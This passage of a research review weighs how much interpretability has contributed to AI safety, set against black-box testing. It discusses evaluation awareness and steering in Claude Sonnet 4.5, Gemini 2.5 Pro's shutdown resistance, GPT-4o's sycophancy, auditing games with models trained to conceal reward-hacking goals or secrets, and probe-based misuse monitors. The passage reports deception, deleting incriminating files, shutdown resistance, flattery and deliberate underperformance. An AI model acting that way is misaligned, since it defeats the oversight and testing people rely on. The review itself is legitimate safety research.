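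Misalignment can also come from examples in a prompt, without any fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a behavioural explanation, in which the model's safety training conflicts with its tendency to follow the context. This fits the finding that telling the model to prioritise the context makes the effect stronger. The explanation predicts which prompts are risky, but it does not specify what counts as context or why bad answers about one subject should lead to bad answers about another.

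### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it recognised tests, so researchers could learn this without looking inside the model. It was harder to tell whether recognising a test caused its good behaviour, including when the model did not mention it. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates.

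Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes how researchers tried to answer this by steering with fourteen vectors. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested and the second as talking to a user. The researchers suppressed one vector at a time and repeated the alignment tests.

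| Test | How often the unsteered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The roughly 8% misbehaviour rate that Google DeepMind's team quotes is the highest result from fourteen steering vectors on one test. Most vectors produced rates of 1–5% or zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering, so the new model misbehaved less often even under the most effective vector. In the financial-crime test, the new model rarely mentioned being tested and still never misbehaved.

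Google DeepMind's team describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic more cautiously suggests that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version from the same training run, which in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training had also improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. A single score on the finished model could not have shown this effect of training.

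All of this assumes that the vectors represent only the recognition of tests. Suppose that one of them, *v*, is the average of a direction for recognising tests, *t*, and a direction for ethical behaviour, *g*. Subtracting it from the activations *h* gives:

*h* − *αv* = *h* − (*α*/2)*t* − (*α*/2)*g*

The model might then misbehave because the researchers had suppressed its ethics, which is effectively adding a misaligned concept. Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule this out, but thinks it less likely because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. Suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE features produced no misaligned actions, so the results probably did not come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. However, this control does not test whether the vectors mix recognition with ethics. The random vectors were the same size as the other SAE vectors, while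 the vectors from paired prompts varied in size.

One transcript adds to the doubt because the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios. Anthropic says steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. In longer simulated tasks, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own.

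Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering, which avoids the confound. It took 1,000 responses from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of four features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned. A more decisive check would use a model organism trained to behave differently in tests, because researchers would know what behaviour the steering should reveal. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project of this kind.

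Black-box methods went some way towards answering the same question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that the model also improved in situations where it lacked the context to know that it was being tested. Anthropic itself used a technique that needs only the scores two models give to each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

This exaggerates whatever has changed from the old model to the new one. With Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests even more often, and in one example it recognised as a test a scenario that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had treated as real. Output scores alone therefore gave some evidence that the model recognised tests without saying so. The steering tested whether that recognition affected its actions, which output scores could not show.

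In response to its findings, Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended that white-box audits become standard in safety evaluation before release. The transcripts alone would have justified the call for more realistic tests. Outputs were also enough to change what Anthropic reported about the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company chose not to publish full results from three families of scenarios because the model had so often said that they were tests, according to a system card passage quoted by Simon Willison.

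### Internals in later system cards

Anthropic used these methods again on Claude Opus 4.5, suppressing representations of evaluation awareness and monitoring features to investigate cases in which the model had deceived by leaving out concerning information. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary by hugobowne, the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes white-box analyses.

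In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. This is stronger evidence of payoff than a citation, because a developer now applies the method to new models. The evidence would be stronger still if Anthropic had delayed a release or retrained a model because of what it found in the internals.

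### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown was visible in the commands it ran. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read the model's reasoning, then stopped the resistance by clarifying the prompt. Changing the prompt provided more important evidence than reading the reasoning, because it directly tested the team's explanation and could have shown it to be wrong.

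Palisade Research's follow-up found that wording mattered for other models too, so the sensitivity was not unique to Gemini. This does not settle whether the models had misunderstood their instructions.

Google DeepMind's team counts the study as a success for interpretability researchers, though not for interpretability in the narrow sense. It argues that designing a careful patching experiment is similar to making a precise edit to a prompt, since both require the researcher to think about rival explanations. That may well be true, and if so, it is a benefit of training people in interpretability. But the team concedes that this way of thinking is not unique to the field, and a good experimental psychologist could presumably have run the same study.

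### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In 2025, GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them too readily. Potts writes that people noticed this from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or particular activations, and no internal monitor gave a warning.

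Potts treats this as a missed test for the field, and says he would have been convinced that interpretability was going to work for safety if it had played a meaningful role in solving the problem. The case is useful as a test because, unlike a model organism, nobody designed it to suit a particular method. It was also a hard test for internal methods, since flattery is Marks's own example of a problem that ordinary machine learning should handle better. OpenAI may have used internal methods without saying so.

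Internals might have been more useful before the release. Wang and colleagues, working with the same model, proposed monitoring features as an early warning of unexpected misbehaviour. Someone could test this by checking whether flattery features had become more active in GPT-4o before users complained. The test would need a black-box baseline, and Anthropic's amplification technique would be a good one. When Anthropic applied it to Sonnet 4.5, the model became noticeably blunter, probably because training had reduced its sycophancy. A developer could use the same technique to check whether any update increases flattery.

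### When internal evidence helped

The internal work was most useful where models' outputs had become poor evidence. Researchers could not trust Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, but steering let them change whether it treated a scenario as a test without rewriting the scenario. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the toxic persona feature became more active while the test score was still zero. Gemini and GPT-4o, by contrast, misbehaved openly, and their developers could change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour stopped. Potts expects such cases to become less typical. To assess a model's risks today, he would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing, but he would also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

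The value of an internal explanation also depended on what people wanted to know. A developer who only wants to stop emergent misalignment can retrain the model on good examples without understanding what caused it. Alignment researchers want to know why training on bad advice about cars should lead a model to suggest robbing a bank, and the persona features gave them a specific explanation to test and dispute. The dispute has been productive, but much of the evidence that narrowed the claims came from changing the training data and observing the outputs.

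None of the four cases fairly compared investigations with and without access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind's team stopped before examining Gemini's internals, so its study cannot show that they would have been uninformative. Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 but did not compare the result with the model's behaviour in the same scenarios rewritten to be convincing. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give comparable investigators the same problem and amount of time, and let only some of them look inside the model.

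## Controlled comparisons with black-box methods

A comparison of investigators with and without internal tools is the closest thing to a direct measurement of counterfactual value, because the group without the tools stands in for a world without the internal research. It measures uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

It can also help estimate the delay *T*. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance of solving a problem in any given week without the tool, and a 25% chance with it. If the weeks are independent, they need ten weeks on average without the tool and four with it, so the tool brings the answer forward by six weeks on average.

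The comparison doesn't measure any value that reaches both groups. If interpretability research has already taught people to design better prompt experiments, investigators without internal tools benefit too, and the uplift leaves this out. The comparison also leaves out knowledge that becomes useful only later or for another question. The result depends heavily on which black-box methods the group without internal tools has, since a tool that adds a lot to casual chats with the model may add nothing to systematic testing.

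### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made such a comparison for behaviour that nobody had planted. They first built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that finds and investigates odd behaviour in language models. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator flags unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it, changing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate AI judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

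In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a program with a function, randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Another AI model, the predictor, read the original transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers left out the cases in between.

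Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. One tool was an SAE with a written description of each feature. Another was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations. The third was a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped investigators find planted behaviour in earlier studies.

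The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

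No tool beat the transcript alone, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help with a second target model either. The uplift for Opus stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 with changes to the number of calls or to how much of the transcript each call covered. The result is more credible because all four researchers had helped develop the activation oracle, and three had also worked on the NLA.

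### Why the tools did not help

The predictor needed information on whether something in the prompt caused the behaviour. The tools' outputs usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three.

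Vaguer hints were common, with at least one appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. On its own, such a hint should raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 61% (0.47 ÷ (0.47 + 0.30)). But the hints mostly repeated what a careful reader could already infer from the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions changed the AUROC by just 0.001.

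The tools did influence individual predictions. For example, when asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its answer if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. It lowered its estimate from 50% to 25% because the NLA's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. Adding the requirement did not change Gemma's answer, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

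In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer. Overall, the NLA reduced Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

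### How far the result extends

The correct answers came from sampling the model, so anyone who can run it can answer the same questions by trying the edits. A full CHIVE investigation costs only about $1–2. Doing well on the test would therefore not be useful in itself, and Karvonen and colleagues present it as a proxy for harder cases that nobody can check. The proxy favours black-box methods because a clean prompt edit can reveal the cause of every behaviour in it. However, the baseline was weak because the predictor could only read a transcript, while a real black-box investigator could have run experiments.

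The researchers also had to exclude steering and patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast. The test therefore does not cover the method Anthropic used to study evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also does not cover circuits or weights, which might contain the causal connections that the activation tools missed. The best possible score is unknown too. Models trained on thousands of these experiments to predict their own behaviour improved greatly, but only to about the level Opus reached by reading transcripts.

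In a summary of their study, Karvonen and colleagues compare CHIVE with the investigations in Anthropic's system cards. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, which the model may represent more clearly, such as writing code to fool a grader. The cards also often include claims about what a model believed, for example that it saw a way around its permissions as legitimate. The researchers point out that such a belief is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise. That is a causal claim, and they think people should treat such claims as only suggestive when they rest on activation-reading tools.

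They add that most system-card case studies don't compare their findings with those of someone who read only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the internal tools contributed. An easy fix would be to have a colleague read the transcript and write down an explanation before anyone used the tools. The system card could then report what the tools added.

A co-author of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* gave a personal view in a comment on the forum version. The co-author had thought the tools might plausibly help and became less confident in them, but had never expected this setting to suit them best. The co-author saw the most promise in cases where black-box methods are hard to apply, such as evaluation awareness in very high-stakes scenarios, or a model that knowingly gives an answer with a flaw too subtle for people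 to notice.

A reader wondered whether many of CHIVE's behaviours were simple correlations from the training data. For example, if most lists of television shows in that data began with the best one, the model might choose the first item without much internal processing for a tool to detect. This could explain some of the failures, but nobody has tested it.

### Suggesting explanations

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of some behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the published cause was among the first three explanations at least 60% of the time.

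One case was a model that had planned the rhyme for its next line. Opus 4.1 gave this as its first guess in only two of ten attempts, but included it in its first three guesses in eight. Neither model could have read the NLA paper, which came out after their training, but Anthropic had published an account of rhyme planning in 2025 that at least one of them may have seen. The other cases don't have this problem, and they suggest that people could often have come up with the tools' hypotheses without the tools. People can usually list the plausible causes of a behaviour, but find it harder to establish which one is right.

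### An auditing game with a planted goal

Tools that examine a model's internals look more useful when researchers have planted the behaviour. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

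This game did compare investigators, but it did not isolate the value of access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues had instilled the goal partly through invented documents about it, so a team that searched the training data could read about the goal there. A developer auditing its own model would also have the training data, so the game was a realistic test of an audit, but it does not show whether the teams would have succeeded with the weights alone. The sample of four teams was also very small. Even if access had made no difference, the one failure would have fallen on the restricted team a quarter of the time.

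Another game provides some evidence that internal access is useful. Taylor and colleagues studied models that deliberately underperform on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

### AuditBench

Human auditing games are expensive, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run repeatedly. They planted one of 14 behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models. They instilled each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, and used a weaker or stronger form of training against confession. The investigator succeeded if one of its ten final guesses named the behaviour, and it made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools.

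With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote varied prompts and collected the answers. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

White-box tools helped in one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. In that group, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference when models had learned from example conversations. When the training against confession was stronger, they lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One method, steering models towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

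The measured value of a tool can depend almost entirely on the baseline. One set of models was biased against the regulation of AI. In the version most favourable to white-box tools, chat alone exposed this bias in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, the investigator noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. But two of the black-box tools with a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16, and the activation oracle in 14. An investigator who already had one of those black-box tools would therefore have gained almost nothing from the SAE.

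The comparison was not perfectly even because the helper model generated varied prompts for the black-box tools, while the SAE and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic ones. A feature related to the hidden behaviour may not activate if none of the prompts relate to that behaviour. Giving the white-box tools the same varied prompts would have shown how much of the difference in results came from the prompts.

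### Hidden knowledge

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind of model had a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret, with or without extra evidence.

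The most effective methods were black-box ones that changed the conversation's format so that the model no longer answered as it had learned to. They succeeded over 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but not for the secret word. White-box methods also beat a simple baseline in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, which had not learned the secrets. These readings helped little or not at all, so the useful evidence came from the hidden knowledge.

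Internal methods were weaker when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. This is a general problem for tools that read activations, because they can find only what the model is representing at that moment.

### Steering and detecting concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods instead of investigators. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two Gemma 2 models. In the steering task, a method had to make a model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated request. An AI judge gave each answer up to 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the request (*r*) and fluency (*f*), and the researchers combined these as a harmonic mean:

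score = 3 ÷ (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method cannot score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. In the detection task, the methods had to recognise which texts contained a concept.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
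| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was best at steering by a wide margin. Simple internal methods were best at detection, but only slightly better than counting words, which suggests that many of the texts were easy to classify. The probe was excellent at detection and almost useless for steering, so being able to read a concept from the activations does not necessarily give researchers a good way to control it.

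The result for SAEs is still in dispute. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that SAEs come close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark if researchers select and label the features with a supervised method. This would be a large improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting. Interpretability may deserve some credit for LoReFT. Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability findings inspired representation fine-tuning, on which LoReFT is based. AxBench treats LoReFT as a baseline for internal methods, so the benefit of those findings is counted toward the baselines.

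AxBench is more informative about requests that a model has no reason to resist than about evaluation awareness, where telling the model "this is not a test" may make it more suspicious. Even a poor steering method could be useful there if no prompt worked.

### Planted and natural behaviour

The results differ partly because a planted behaviour can leave unusual traces. Karvonen and colleagues explain that narrow fine-tuning often activates a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. An investigator can look for such a concept without knowing what the model is hiding. But in CHIVE, the cause was usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations did not distinguish it from everything else there.

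The details of training can create these traces by accident. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations. These models' activations became biased towards the secret, which made the white-box methods look unrealistically good on the secret-word model. They retrained the models with at least ten times as many unrelated examples as examples containing the secret, and reported the weaker results.

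Black-box methods can benefit from artificial training too. One AuditBench tool has a model continue raw text. With a helper model, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because it led them to produce text similar to those documents. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned from conversations. Model organisms may therefore exaggerate the success of both black-box and interpretability methods, and it is hard to know which benefits more.

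CHIVE's natural behaviours may not be a better guide than planted ones to the cases that worry alignment researchers. A scheming model might have a persistent goal that the prompt does not mention, which would resemble a planted behaviour more than a mistake about function inputs. But if that goal had developed gradually over a long training run, its traces might be much harder to notice than those of a brief fine-tuning. CHIVE provides good evidence about everyday behaviour but weak evidence about hidden goals, which researchers still depend on model organisms to study.

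### Weak tools and weak investigators

A tool can provide the right evidence and still produce no uplift if the investigator doesn't use it well. In AuditBench, the investigator never tried the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. When the investigator ran the black-box tools itself, they did no better than ordinary chat, but the same methods became the best in the study once a helper model ran them. Similarly, an SAE gave the investigator features about programming competitions when the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

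CHIVE provides stronger evidence against the tools themselves. The researchers improved the instructions by hand and had another AI model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. On short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so it couldn't fail by choosing the wrong tokens. None of this helped, and the descriptions almost never stated the cause. The investigator still mattered, since the NLA's misleading descriptions hurt Gemini a lot but Opus and GPT-5.5 only a little.

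### A more decisive experiment

A better study would compare four groups, which would use ordinary chat, the best black-box tools, internal tools, or both kinds of tool together. The most important result would be:

added value of internals = success with both − success with the best black-box tools

Every group would have the same amount of time and computing power, and the researchers would put as much work into making the internal tools easy to use as into the black-box ones. They would need about 385 independent investigations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level. That many is impractical for human teams but not for AI investigators. A smaller group of human experts could check whether people get more out of the tools than AI investigators do.

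The cases should include natural behaviours whose causes the researchers can establish without editing prompts. In one published NLA case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. A developer can confirm such a cause by correcting the data and retraining the model, without showing the investigators the data or the result. This case would be too easy because Claude could often guess the cause from a description, so researchers should favour cases where such guesses fail.

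Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural methods miss. For evaluation awareness, a developer could test this with records of real use. Before a model's release, one group would use any black-box tests to forecast how often the model will misbehave in particular kinds of task. A second group would make the same forecasts with the same tests, but could also steer the model or read its activations. After release, the developer would compare both sets of forecasts with the observed rates. If the second group's forecasts were consistently more accurate, internal access would have helped answer a question that is hard to answer well with ordinary tests.

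## Uptake in training and in other safety work

Developers can use an interpretability method before such an experiment is done, and their choices are also evidence of its value. Each level of uptake needs a different kind of record. A reference list is enough to prove a citation, but to prove adoption, a developer has to state that it trained or monitored a released model with the method, or publish code that does so. A changed decision is harder to prove because an auditor has to know what the developer would have done otherwise. The best record would be a plan written before the finding, followed by the revised plan and a comparison with the alternatives.

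### Training methods that edit activations

In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, the method that kept a model from learning a misleading cue even though every training example contained it. The researchers look for directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept, then delete them throughout fine-tuning. If *v* is one of these directions, scaled to length 1, the activations *h* become:

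*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Deleting the directions that represent an unwanted concept during training prevents the model from using that concept to fit the training examples, so it has to learn another way. The deletion stops when training ends. Someone has to work out which directions represent the concept, so this method depends more on interpreting the model than a probe does.

Preventative steering adds the unwanted concept instead. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a use for persona vectors, which are directions that represent traits such as evil or flattery. To find the vector for evil, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. They keep the answers that a judge model confirms and subtract one set of average activations from the other:

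*e* = average *h* for evil answers − average *h* for helpful answers

During fine-tuning, researchers add the vector *αe* to the model's activations. This already makes the model more evil, so bad training examples put less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. They stop adding the vector after training, and the model should then behave well.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventative steering with methods that do not change activations in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. One alternative, a KL penalty, penalizes changes to the model's next-token probabilities. Another, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that it is evil, so that the bad answers follow from the instruction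 and need not become part of its character. The simplest alternative mixes harmless conversations into the training data.

Kaczér and colleagues also devised a way to choose those conversations. They gave each one a score based on how badly models predict its answer:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) ÷ loss of aligned model

They added the highest-scoring conversations, leaving out refusals because these made the model less coherent. The table gives the average reduction in misalignment across four datasets for a 7-billion-parameter model. The maths scores come from a separate test, in which a smaller model was trained with reinforcement learning.

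| Method | Reduction in emergent misalignment | Maths accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 97% | 38.3% |
| Selected harmless data | 94% | not tested |
| KL penalty | 92% | 87.7% |
| Random harmless data | 87% | 91.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 91.0% |

Preventative steering reduced misalignment the most, but its lead over selected data is small, given that each misalignment score comes from a single training run. Its failure in the maths test was much larger than that lead. The model scored 66.3% before training and lower after training with steering, on a task it should have learned. With steering at a fifth of the strength, the model learned nothing. Preventative steering did let models learn ordinary tasks from worked examples, including arithmetic with swapped symbols, which the KL penalty kept them from learning. Kaczér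 and colleagues concluded that selected data worked best overall, and selecting it requires only the probabilities that models give to text.

Developers seem to prefer another rival method, inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that preventative steering and KL penalties are not commonly part of production training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that developers use inoculation prompting in frontier deployments, even though it did worst in the table. It needs only a changed prompt and no extra data, and it did better in Kaczér and colleagues' larger model. *Conditional misalignment* also cites a reinforcement learning study in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. However, the model may still misbehave when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. A white-box method that fixed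 this problem might have a better chance of adoption.

Preventative steering has its own side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages flattery or made-up facts, and steered against each trait. Even at the highest strength, the models' scores for making things up stayed at 70% or above. Their willingness to help with harmful requests changed far more, and in one model the success rate of such requests fell from 91% to 6%. Steering may just have repaired damage from the training data, which had made the models much less likely to refuse.

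That side effect was welcome, but steering against flattery in a Llama model raised the success rate from 8% to 12%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only for lost capability would have missed both effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, which makes the smaller change especially uncertain.

An older method, latent adversarial training, aims to make a model robust to problems that nobody has found yet. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains it to handle them. The latent version searches for a small change *δ* to the activations instead:

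minimise over weights: the largest loss(*h* + *δ*) that any *δ* of limited size can cause

Orgad and colleagues list work by Casper and colleagues (2024) as an example of interpretability informing a training decision. They say Casper and colleagues used this method to remove backdoors and improve robustness, building on insights about how models represent concepts. But the search for *δ* is automatic, and nobody has to understand what the change means. The example is also a research result, which is weaker evidence of uptake than use in a released model.

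### Registers, attention sinks and gates

The cases of adoption are clearer in model architecture, though their origins look more like debugging. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023 Darcet and colleagues investigated stray spots in these models' attention maps, which show where a model attends. The spots came from tokens with unusually large activations, mostly in plain areas of background. Simple classifiers could recover little about the patch from these tokens but a lot about the whole image. This suggested that the model was using uninformative patches as working memory. Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the spots disappeared.

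Language models show a related pattern. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. Many heads put the surplus weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023 while trying to make models process endless streams of text. The models failed when the software discarded the first tokens to save memory, and keeping those tokens solved the problem.

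A gate gives the head another option:

output = *g* ⊙ attention output

As in Mamba, the model computes the gate value *g* from the current token. When a head has nothing to contribute, *g* can be near 0, so the head no longer needs a sink. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared many positions for a gate and found that one directly after attention improved performance and largely removed the sinks. Qwen then used this design in its released model Qwen3-Next.

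All three projects examined models' internals, so they count as interpretability in a broad sense. But engineers would have investigated spoiled attention maps and a breakdown on long texts anyway, because these faults are visible, and the work on gates, an old device, was largely a search for a better design. Studying the internals probably saved some trial and error by explaining why the faults occurred, but it is hard to argue for a long delay *T* in any of these cases. As with induction heads, the benefits went mostly to capability.

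### Probes as misuse monitors

The best-documented use of interpretability in safety work is monitoring. Developers want to catch users who ask for help with cyberattacks, but checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost of running the first. A probe costs much less because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed such probes at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The simplest kind scores every token and averages the scores, which fails when an attack is hidden in a long text. If 20 consecutive harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,980 tokens in a prompt score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The probe they chose averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and returns the highest average, which in this example is 10. They trained it only on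 short prompts; training on long ones would have cost 22 times as much.

The table compares these two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the same prompts. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks that Gemini had disguised | Overall error |
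|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The chosen probe did slightly worse than Flash overall but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the remaining 8% to Flash, their combined error was lower than that of either alone. With another setting, the combination still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide, though, and the probes do little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

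Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini, which is good evidence that the method was adopted. In studies from 2025 and 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also found probes promising and cost-effective for detecting misuse and jailbreaks. A low cost could change a decision if it let a developer check every request instead of a sample, but Kramár and colleagues do not say what Google would have done without probes.

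It is less clear that interpretability deserves the credit, because developers would have had most of the techniques involved even if mechanistic interpretability had never existed. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to a series of papers from 2015 to 2018 on whether activations contained information such as sentence length or grammatical categories. "Mechanistic interpretability" became an established term only later. Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. They also note that taking the maximum over short windows was already common in text classification, and that combining classifiers that need little compute with ones that need more goes back to at least 2001.

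The best probes here passed the activations through a small neural network first, so they were not linear. This weakens the argument that later research helped by giving people better reasons to expect simple directions to represent useful concepts. AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, found a design that performed about as well as the chosen probe. These results come from good engineering with labelled data, and Marks would not count them as a success for understanding. The field may have contributed more through its people. Neel Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, who both worked on the algorithms inside small networks, helped write the Gemini paper.

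### Automated researchers and their choice of methods

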